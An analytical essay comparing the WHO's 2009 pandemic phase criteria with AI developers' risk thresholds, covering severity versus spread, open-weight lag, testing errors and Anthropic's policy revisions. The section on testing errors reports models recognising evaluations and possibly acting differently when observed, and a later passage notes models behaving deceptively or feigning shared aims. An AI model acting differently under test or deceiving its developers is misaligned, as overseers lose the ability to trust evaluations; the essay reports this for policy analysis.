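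Hospital figures can mislead too. The committee cites a study of 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June 2009. Fifty-eight of them, or 6.5 percent, became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. The committee called these figures alarming, particularly as the virus was affecting young people disproportionately. But the deaths, about 24 in all, were 2.7 percent of the patients in the study and a far smaller share of everyone infected. Admission policy also affects such figures. Early in the pandemic, Mexico admitted every case to hospital to limit the spread, which would make its average patient look less ill than one in a country that admitted only serious cases.

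### Tools that measure both

The CDC later replaced its index with a framework that rates spread and severity separately. Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues described it in *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (2013). In the first weeks, officials rate each as either low to moderate or moderate to high, which places the virus in one of four cells. When better data arrive, they rate transmissibility on a five-point scale and clinical severity on a seven-point scale. They can use several measures for each, such as how often an infected person passes the virus to others in the household, or the ratio of deaths to hospital admissions. That ratio is useful early because it does not depend on counting people who stayed at home.

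The coarse first step partly answers the worry about false precision. It would have let officials record that H1N1 was spreading easily while leaving its severity open. It would not have fixed the problem with the Mexican ratio, though, because any sensible dividing line would separate 5.9 percent from 0.05 percent.

The WHO's own method, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA), dates from 2017. Countries assess how easily the virus spreads, how serious the illness is, and how much it affects health services and society. Each country compares its figures with its own past influenza seasons, so a country with few intensive care beds isn't measured against one with many. This addresses the objection that led to the index's rejection in 2008, but it produces no single global number. Countries can also use PISA in ordinary seasons, as the Review Committee had wanted.

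### Which axis the AI thresholds use

For AI, severity is the harm each use of a capability does, and spread is how many people can obtain the capability. A developer can change the spread without changing the model. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Anthropic's two newest products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

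Most published thresholds concern severity. The table quotes the OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (September 2025) thresholds from Anterola and colleagues. The description of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds comes from the company's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair of models, which appeared in September.

| Threshold | Key words | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors | Severity, and the skill a user needs |
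| OpenAI, cyber, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Severity, and the number of attacks one user can run |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Severity and spread, combined |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | the same phrase, for "low to medium resourced actors" | Severity and spread, combined, and the resources a user needs |
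| Anthropic, known weapons | help for someone with "a basic technical background" | Severity, and the skill a user needs |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally replacing rare expert talent" | Severity, and the expertise the model supplies |

Several of these thresholds refer to the user's skill, which is easy to mistake for spread. Skill affects how many people could misuse a model if they had access to it, but not how many have access. A model that could coach any novice through making a weapon would meet OpenAI's condition even if it were kept on one computer in a locked room. Only Google DeepMind's wording accounts for access, because it refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people attempt an attack. However, it doesn't specify how much harm is "severe" or what kind of release to assume when estimating that harm.

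Words such as "significantly" cause the same trouble as "moderate" did in 2009. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a team with expert backing and moderate resources, cause far more damage than COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic conceded that many models already met this condition if it was read literally. Anthropic did not treat the threshold as crossed because it thought that reading missed the risk it had in mind. In May it issued version 3.3 of its policy, which revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

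The company thinks the scarcity of experts prevents such weapons, so its newer wording is about whether a model can replace those experts. This gives testers something more definite to look for. However, an outsider relying on the old wording would have thought the threshold had been crossed when the company did not.

### How quickly a capability spreads

The largest jump in spread happens when a developer publishes a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

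The open-weight lag is the time before a model with downloadable weights matches what a closed model could already do. Because the strongest models are closed, the lag shows roughly how long a new capability stays under its developers' control. Lee and Barry (2026) measured it for the research group Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on their index of cyber ability, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a cyber capability that first appears in a closed model in January will be available in a downloadable model in July or August.

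Estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier on cyber tasks vary with the test. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that each test one skill, and almost seven months behind on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI considers the network comparison weaker because it had fewer simulations. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

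The lag is shorter for general ability than for cyber ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December. A developer planning for a cyber threshold should use the cyber figure, but cautiously, because past lags may not apply to sudden jumps. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large gains of two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

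Price also affects how many people can use a capability. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the weakest of these in the simulation, so its lower price came partly from lower ability. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Hardware limits spread less than it once did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models within a year.

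Theft is harder to account for because the thief may be the only person who knows about it. If someone steals the weights of a closed model, the capability spreads in a day, and a developer that assesses spread from its own customer list would miss it. Any claim that few people can obtain a model therefore depends partly on the company's security.

### Errors in testing a model

Spread can be hard to trace, but severity is usually more uncertain because it depends on capability tests. As with the fatality ratio, some errors in these tests overstate severity and others understate it.

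Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance by giving it good instructions, tools, and enough time and computing power. AISI did no special elicitation on the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly understate their capabilities. The computing budget alone can change a result, as in The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A threshold tied to this test therefore has to specify a token budget. Otherwise, a developer could clear a model that could cross the threshold when used by a criminal with more money.

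The simulations can also overstate how capable a model would be in practice, because they have no human defenders and don't penalize the model for setting off alarms. A model that completes the attack in AISI's network might fail against a well-defended company, just as a virus that looked deadly among hospital patients was much less deadly in the wider population.

Some tests are too easy to show where a model's ability ends. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, hoping to establish an upper limit quickly, but could not. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

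Models that recognise a test add another source of error. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, not what it can do, so the figure does not show that the model hid any abilities, though the concern is that it could. Apollo Research (2026), a safety laboratory, warns that if a model capable of deception also recognises tests, it could appear harmless in them and act differently once people are using it.

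To check whether such suspicions affect behaviour, Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity. They linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of which way these choices changed the results, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct for the effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

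These errors can be hard to tell apart, as Anthropic's trials on biological weapons show. The trials compared people who had a model's help with people who did not, and Anthropic had said in advance that a doubling of the score would be a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues report that scores with help were 1.82 times those without it for Claude Opus 4, and 1.97 times for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at the task, or it may have given less help because it detected the trial. The difference may also have been chance, since the trials were small and Anthropic gave no margin of error.

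### Putting the thresholds into one unit

Anterola and colleagues try to make the companies' thresholds comparable by converting them into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Assessors estimate the harm from each kind of attack using the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. They make this estimate with and without the AI model, add up the differences across all kinds of attack, and multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The harm per success is severity in the narrow sense, while the number of attempts and the release factor reflect spread. AI can also raise the chance of success, for example by helping an unskilled attacker through a difficult step.

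The calculation for cyberattacks starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). By this calculation, a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year if the public could use it through the developer's servers. Nearly three quarters of the increase comes from phishing, common malware and other low-skill attacks, each of which does little damage. To keep the increase below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to less than 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5 percent, of what public access would allow.

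These figures are illustrative. Anterola and colleagues used their own judgement to set the release factors and many of the other inputs, and they assumed no benefit from defenders' use of AI. They took the $1 billion mark from California's law, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. The result for public access is fairly robust, since it stays well above $1 billion even if AI helps defenders stop all the low-skill attacks. The result for access limited to vetted users is less robust because it depends on safeguards that nobody outside the companies has measured.

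For this reason, their proposed cyber threshold does not depend on the dollar estimate. A model meets the lowest level when it completes all 32 steps of The Last Ones within 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten according to an April AISI report, and in six of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold that would trigger safeguards for Mythos Preview, the stronger model. A shared threshold would have required both companies to act.

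The proposal has a statistical weakness. Anterola and colleagues do not want one lucky attempt to be enough, so they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts fail. The rule therefore requires only one success, which becomes much more likely with more attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of meeting the condition in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. Ten failures would not prove much either, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten attempts about once in eighteen tests. The proposal does require testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, which prevents a developer from choosing a convenient number afterwards.

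For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a numerical threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. A model that raises the chance of success in planning from 50 to 100 percent can at most double the overall chance, which stays small if the later practical stages remain very difficult. No existing test meets all three requirements of being hard enough for current models, independently validated and able to cover the whole sequence. There are also too few real attacks to check the estimates against, whereas cybercrime produces a steady supply of incidents.

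They propose a different condition for automated AI research, which is that a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. The number of people with access hardly matters here, because a model could have this effect even if only its developer were using it.

### Two hypothetical models

The grid below uses invented models and numbers. Model A could help an attacker do $1 billion of damage, but its developer offers it only to 50 vetted organisations. Model B helps with attacks that do $200,000 of damage on average, and its developer has published the weights.

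| | Few people can obtain it | Anyone can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher severity | Model A | Model A, if its weights leak |
| Lower severity | Model B before release | Model B |

Suppose someone attempts to misuse Model A once every ten years, with a 20 percent chance of success and $1 billion in harm if the attempt succeeds. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $20 million a year. Suppose Model B leads to 10,000 extra attempts a year, of which 5 percent succeed, each causing $200,000 in harm. Its expected harm is 10,000 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $100 million a year. A ladder based on severity ranks Model A higher, while one based on spread or expected harm ranks Model B higher.

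If criminals stole Model A's weights and made five attempts a year with the same success rate, its expected harm would rise fiftyfold to $1 billion a year, though the model would be no more capable. Expected harm also doesn't distinguish rare disasters from frequent small losses. Even without the theft, Model A has about a 2 percent chance each year of causing a billion-dollar disaster, while Model B causes about 500 small losses a year that insurers and police could plan for.

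### Design question: one ladder or two axes?

A single ladder of severity thresholds is easier to commit to and harder to dispute. If a threshold requires strong safeguards, a developer that crosses it can't excuse itself by saying that only a few trusted customers have the model, a claim that outsiders would struggle to check. The ladder also covers a model that only its developer uses, such as one that speeds up AI research, whose low spread would be falsely reassuring. It also requires fewer estimates. The first Mexican figures would have put H1N1 in the top severity category when it belonged in the bottom one, and combining measures doesn't remove an error that large.

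If AI has a single ladder, though, it should measure severity rather than spread, which the WHO's upper phases measured. Confirming spread first was right in 2009 because laboratories could establish it before anyone could establish severity. With AI, severity can usually be established first, because a developer can test a model before anyone outside the company has it. By the time a dangerous capability has spread through published weights, the developer can no longer withdraw it.

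The case for measuring severity and spread separately is that different safeguards act on each. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests limits the harm a user can do with it, while vetting customers and guarding the weights limit who can use it without such restraints. Spread can change after the model has passed its tests, through theft, falling prices or a rival's open release, and a scale based on severity alone would not reflect this. The open-weight lag gives governments and defenders a date to work towards, which a severity rating does not. Developers and governments could start with the coarse version that Reed and colleagues designed for the first weeks of a pandemic, which has two levels on each axis, and leave one axis unrated until the evidence improves.

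A framework can measure both severity and spread but use only one of them as the trigger. The Review Committee wanted spread to define a pandemic and severity to be measured alongside it. An AI framework could reverse these roles, so that severity triggers the safeguards and a regularly updated estimate of spread helps determine how strict they need to be. The developer would then need a minimum set of safeguards that applies however low the estimate of spread is. Otherwise, a low estimate could be used to avoid the safeguards that severity had triggered.

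## Definitions and changes to the rules

Because the WHO's top phases did not depend on severity, critics accused it of removing severity from its definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist, argued at a January 2010 hearing of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly that the WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had changed the definition and lowered the threshold. Flynn (2010) reported to the assembly in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* that there was "clear evidence" of changes. He called their timing "highly inappropriate", even if the WHO had not meant to speed up the declaration.

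The WHO changed two texts nine days apart in the spring of 2009: the planning guidance that contained the phases and a short description of pandemics on its website. Only the guidance governed the declaration. The new guidance loosened the criteria for the kind of virus that could cause a pandemic, which mattered for H1N1, but did not change how ill the virus had to make people.

### The guidance of 1999, 2005 and 2009

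Virologists sort influenza A viruses into subtypes by two surface proteins, H and N, which give them names such as H5N1. The virus carries its genes in eight segments, and two influenza viruses that infect the same cell can exchange some of them. The resulting virus, called a reassortant, can be new to people's immune systems without belonging to a new subtype.

The WHO's three successive plans set these conditions for declaring a pandemic:

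| Plan | Kind of virus | Spread | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A new subtype | Several outbreaks in at least one country, and spread to other countries | Signs that the virus would probably cause serious illness and death in some part of the population |
| 2005 | A new subtype, meaning one that had not circulated in people for at least several decades | "Increased and sustained transmission in the general population" | One of several factors in judging earlier phases, but not a condition for Phase 6 |
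| 2009 | An animal virus, or a reassortant of animal and human viruses | Sustained community-level outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region and in one country of another | Not a condition |

The WHO had dropped the requirement for serious illness by 2005, four years before H1N1 appeared. Its 2005 plan allowed it to declare Phase 6 based on transmission alone. Flynn instead attributed the removal of an epidemic's impact and severity as a criterion to the 2009 update.

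The 2005 plan still required a new subtype. Other H1N1 viruses had been causing seasonal influenza since 1977, so on a strict reading the 2009 H1N1 virus could not have reached Phase 6 however far it spread. The 1999 plan would have excluded it for the same reason, although the virus might well have met that plan's severity condition. The condition required serious illness in at least one segment of the population, and the virus was unusually dangerous for pregnant women and younger people.

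Wodarg was therefore right that an older rule would have prevented the declaration, but a rule that excluded this virus because of its subtype needed correcting. Planners cared about subtypes because people were unlikely to have immunity to a new one. Although many people over 65 had some immunity to the 2009 virus, which came from pigs, antibodies against seasonal H1N1 did not seem to protect against it.

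The 17-month revision must have started in about November 2007, more than a year before the first known cases, so it is very unlikely that the WHO wrote the new plan with H1N1 in mind. The WHO could still have changed a single phrase late in the revision, and only a comparison with the earlier drafts could rule that out.

The timing was still unfortunate. The guidance went online on 25 April, the day the Emergency Committee first met, so health officials had to learn new conditions for Phases 4 to 6 while the WHO was already applying them. Introducing a new rule on the first day of an emergency gave critics a reason to be suspicious. Flynn's report wrongly dates the change to May, when the alert already stood at Phase 5. That would have been a worse fault, because the WHO would have been changing the conditions just before declaring Phase 6.

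### The edited web page

For more than six years, the WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness opened by describing an influenza pandemic as epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, after a CNN reporter asked about the wording, the WHO removed that phrase without any notice of the change. In the new text, it explained that pandemics could be mild or severe.

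This was a sensible correction, since the old sentence had been inconsistent with the WHO's own plan since 2005. It also had no effect on the alert, because the WHO had declared Phase 5 five days earlier and the move to Phase 6 depended on the guidance. But anyone with a copy of the old page could compare the two versions, and the WHO had published no record of when or why it made the change.

The WHO's explanations made matters worse. A spokeswoman, Nathalie Boudou, said the old definition had been an error and that a pandemic meant outbreaks in at least two WHO regions, whatever their severity. The two-region condition had appeared only in the April guidance. The WHO later maintained that the old sentence was a description and had never been part of the formal definition. It also said the sentence had been on the website "for some months", although it had been there since at least early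 2003. One of its communications officers conceded that readers could have taken the sentence for a definition, and that the WHO was at fault for confusing description with definition.

In its draft report of March 2011, the Review Committee criticised the WHO for "inadequately dispelling confusion about the definition of a pandemic" and for its reluctance to admit its part in the misunderstanding. The committee found the old sentence understandable, given what planners expected of H5N1. That is a weak excuse, because the sentence was already online when only 18 human cases of H5N1 were known. The committee also called for the WHO to track changes to its web pages. A dated note under the new text, giving the old wording and the reason for the edit, would have taken almost no effort and answered most of the later questions.

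### Did the WHO have a definition?

None of the three plans contained a formal definition of pandemic influenza, although the WHO insisted that its definition had never changed and its critics insisted that it had. The plans did contain conditions for declaring a pandemic or a phase, and those conditions changed. The WHO also defended the declaration by saying that H1N1 had met "clearly defined" criteria that were "hard to bend". This fairly described the Phase 6 criterion in June, but the WHO had replaced the previous criterion only seven weeks earlier.

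Without an agreed definition, people could understand "pandemic" differently. Governments had written separate plans for pandemics because they expected something much worse than seasonal influenza. The WHO had written in a 2005 document that in a pandemic "large numbers of deaths will occur". It is hard to see why a pandemic needs its own plan if it can be no worse than an ordinary winter. On this argument, severity was part of what "pandemic" meant, regardless of what the phases measured, and the public had good reason to be confused when the WHO announced a pandemic and called it moderate.

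Epidemiologists already had a standard definition of a pandemic: an epidemic that covers a very wide area, crosses borders and usually affects many people. H1N1 met this definition several weeks before June 2009. A definition based on spread does no harm if governments use other evidence to choose their response. The European Union's disease control agency worked this way in 2009, publishing regular risk assessments that listed what was still unknown about the virus.

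Another, less convincing defence of the WHO is that it declared the pandemic on 29 April, when it moved to Phase 5, five days before it edited the web page. The 2009 guidance does group Phases 5 and 6 together as the pandemic period in several places. But it reserves the announcement that a global pandemic is under way for Phase 6, and Chan did not make that announcement until 11 June.

### How Anthropic has revised its thresholds

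AI developers revise their rules much more often than the WHO did. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It made several of the changes around the time it had to apply the text it was changing.

| Version | What changed | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard for the company's third safety level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Anthropic activated that level's safeguards the same month |
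| 3.0, February 2026 | The unconditional promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards ended | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold |
| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons became narrower | In April, Anthropic had conceded that many models met the old wording if read literally |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research became narrower | The change took effect a week before the date on which the next risk report assessed the company's models |

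The reasons for each change matter more than its timing, which alone does not show bad faith. People find the faults in a rule when they try to apply it, so honest corrections and convenient ones tend to come at the same moments.

Anthropic justified the May 2025 change by arguing that the danger it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model. It argued that a jailbreak, which gets round a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had made it well before the standard was due to apply.

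The new threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year usefully stops the baseline from rising with each new model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts, not other routes to such weapons.

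The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to word. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 and split it into two levels the following March. In February 2026 it became a test of whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the rate of progress. These differ because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double that rate, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

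In July, Anthropic settled another ambiguity. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold, the same pace as before. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold progress (3 × 3 = 9) now take one. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady trend might continue at the same pace.

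That reasoning is sound, but the result was so close that a small change in wording could decide it. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private risk report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, just short of the required doubling. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

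Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, so it did not use the narrower wording to avoid it for long. It announced this in a securities filing, almost as quietly as the WHO had edited its page, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Zinner compared three versions of the same paragraph in the company's filings. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold and deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner could trace the changes because every version of the filing was public and dated.

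### The promise to pause

The most criticized change altered the response to a threshold rather than the threshold's wording. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

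Since February 2026, Anthropic's firm promises to delay have depended on its competitors, and they apply only to models past the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety. Neither promise applies in a close race where one competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and its pause on general releases in November shows that a company can pause without a rule requiring it.

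Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy was that a pause by one developer might leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It also doubted that it could meet the old policy's higher levels alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It also said that detailed lists of controls written years in advance had proved too rigid.

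The point about rigid lists reflects experience that Anthropic did not have in 2023. The argument about competitors is less new. Anthropic had competitors when it made the original promise, and the policy had always allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to need the exception, though it acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead.

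According to Mowshowitz, many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. If Anthropic can't make such a commitment, he asks, why should anyone else? The policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it, so the company can reply that it followed its own rules. But outsiders cannot rely on a promise that a company may withdraw when keeping it becomes a burden, and the original policy had led many of them to believe that Anthropic was binding itself.

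OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 version stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk, while Google DeepMind's September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is much the same danger. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. Such a clause weakens the original commitment, but everyone can see the exception before the company uses it.

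Some critics would go further and hold developers to "retroactive" if-then commitments. A developer would work out what it would have promised several years ago and act as if it had promised it. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause once AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims, and models have since done these things or come close. The exercise is a useful check on whether people have come to accept behaviour that would once have alarmed them, but it is a poor basis for a rule because whoever writes the imaginary promise already knows which conditions models have met. Old expectations can also be wrong. If the WHO had treated the old sentence on its website as a commitment, it would have had to wait for "enormous numbers" of deaths before declaring a pandemic.

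### Design question: how can a rule be improved without seeming to be moved?

A ban on all changes would be a mistake because, as Mowshowitz points out, developers who could never relax a rule would have to avoid writing strict ones. He wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and thinks developers should sometimes keep following a rule they have come to regard as silly.

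**Frozen versions.** A developer could judge each model by the version of the policy in force when its training began. The company then couldn't adjust a threshold after seeing the results, and governments and customers would have a stable text to plan around. But the company may have to apply a rule it knows is faulty. For example, freezing the WHO's 2005 plan would have kept H1N1 out of Phase 6 because of its subtype.

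A developer can avoid this by giving its verdict under both the old wording and the new. Readers can then see whether the revision changed the verdict for that model, and by how much. The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* include a section on changes to the policy, with entries for both updated thresholds, so Anthropic already has a place to report what the old wording would have implied.

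Anthropic's public record of policy changes is much better than the WHO's was in 2009. Anthropic keeps old versions online, dates each change and gives reasons. For most of the recent versions, it also publishes a redline, a copy with the changes marked. But it lists no redline for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite and the most important revision. A company's own summary can also play down a change. On its website, Anthropic described the April revision as minor, but in the log inside the policy it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the AI research threshold.

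Anthropic keeps a more informative record of its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original text of each former goal, with the date it was set, the target date and the outcome. One goal from February 2026, to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the company's outside testers, was due in January 2027 and completed in October. A similar page for thresholds could not prevent bad changes, but it would make them harder to hide by showing each old wording beside its replacement and listing any model whose status the change affected.

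**Notice periods.** Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give any notice. A 60-day delay would let outsiders object before a weaker rule applied. But the five versions of 2026 came 27 to 43 days apart, so with that delay the company would have had to make fewer, larger revisions, and faulty wording would have stayed in force longer. A notice period could apply only to changes that weaken a rule, with stricter rules taking effect at once, but people may disagree about which changes weaken a rule. Anthropic presented its July revision as a clarification of what the threshold had always been meant to capture, but it excluded a case that the earlier wording might have covered.

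A ban on changing the rules during a live assessment answers the critics' complaint most directly, because it stops a developer from changing the test while it is deciding whether a model has passed. The ban needs a clear starting point. If one had applied to the WHO from 12 April 2009, when it first asked Mexico about the outbreak, the WHO would have had to hold back its new guidance and face H1N1 with a plan that did not cover it. AI developers assess models almost continuously, so a general ban might never end. It would be more practical to fix the wording for each model from the start of its final tests until the developer publishes the result. Testers will still occasionally find an error that cannot wait, and exceptions for such errors would be credible only if someone other than the developer had to approve them.

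## What each level sets off

Clear wording helps people agree on when a virus or a model has reached a level, but someone must then act. In its report to the WHO, the Review Committee found that the influenza phase system had "more stages than differentiated responses". The 2009 guidance had six phases but grouped its recommended actions under three headings: preparation in Phases 1 to 3, containment in Phase 4, and response to a pandemic in Phases 5 and 6. Health ministries therefore had little new to do when the alert moved from Phase 5 to Phase 6, yet that move brought vaccine contracts into force in several European countries.

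### One ladder with three uses

The committee concluded that people had used the phases to plan ahead, to describe the global situation and, in some countries, to order action. It recommended separating these uses. A description of the global situation has to be the same for everyone, but the right time to act depends on where the virus is.

In 2009, the WHO's phase declarations came late for some countries that the virus reached early, and too soon for countries it reached later. Laboratories confirmed Britain's first cases, in Scotland, on 27 April, the day the WHO declared Phase 4. By then Britain had activated its plan, and its health agency was advising doctors and the public. When the WHO declared Phase 6, about 120 of the 194 countries bound by the treaty had no confirmed cases. A plan that tied emergency measures to Phase 6 would have started them in those countries too. Some governments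 acted on the global phase before they had reported any cases.

Even inside the WHO, the top phase did not start a distinct operation. When Chan announced Phase 6, the work of managing the pandemic went back to the organisation's usual departments. The WHO did not formally announce a new management structure for the pandemic until 7 September, almost three months later.

### What the national plans contained

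WHO staff reviewed 119 national plans against an 88-item checklist and found that 68 percent followed the phases in the WHO's 2005 guidance. Only about half of the countries had their own triggers for starting a national response, and only 8 percent had tested their plans in an exercise before the pandemic.

The 2005 phases were also out of date by the time countries needed them. Phase 5 had meant larger clusters of cases with only local spread, but the April 2009 guidance redefined it as community outbreaks in two countries. When Chan declared Phase 5 on 29 April, a ministry with a plan based on the 2005 phases would have found instructions for an earlier stage of the outbreak.

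Few plans reached below the national level. While 72 percent of countries had a national committee for pandemic preparedness, only 13 percent had regional or local committees and 5 percent had regional or local plans. This matters because local authorities often run the hospitals and clinics that have to carry out a national plan.

In every report the committee saw, countries said their advance preparation had been valuable, and the committee thought the planning process had mattered as much as the documents. But when health officials from across the Americas met in September 2009 to compare experiences, they found that the measures they had planned for H5N1 did not entirely suit a virus that spread more easily and did less harm.

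An independent review of Britain's response observed that officials who lack information in an emergency tend to assume the worst case and commit resources to match. A plan written for a single severe scenario makes this more likely, because it gives them no smaller response to choose.

### Why containment came too late

Phase 4 was the only phase with an action of its own, rapid containment, and the WHO had prepared well for it. In 2006, Roche had agreed to donate the stockpile of its drug oseltamivir, which it held in Switzerland and Maryland. The WHO placed another two million donated courses at its own offices and at a United Nations depot in Dubai. WHO staff rehearsed the shipping with the World Food Programme. In 2008, they began preparing to release the drugs after a media report that H5N1 was spreading between people in Indonesia. The report turned out to be a rumour, but it let the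 WHO check its plans.

In 2009, laboratories did not link the Mexican outbreak to the new virus until 23 April, which was too late to start containment. The WHO allowed three weeks for starting it, and even counted from early March, that period ended before April.

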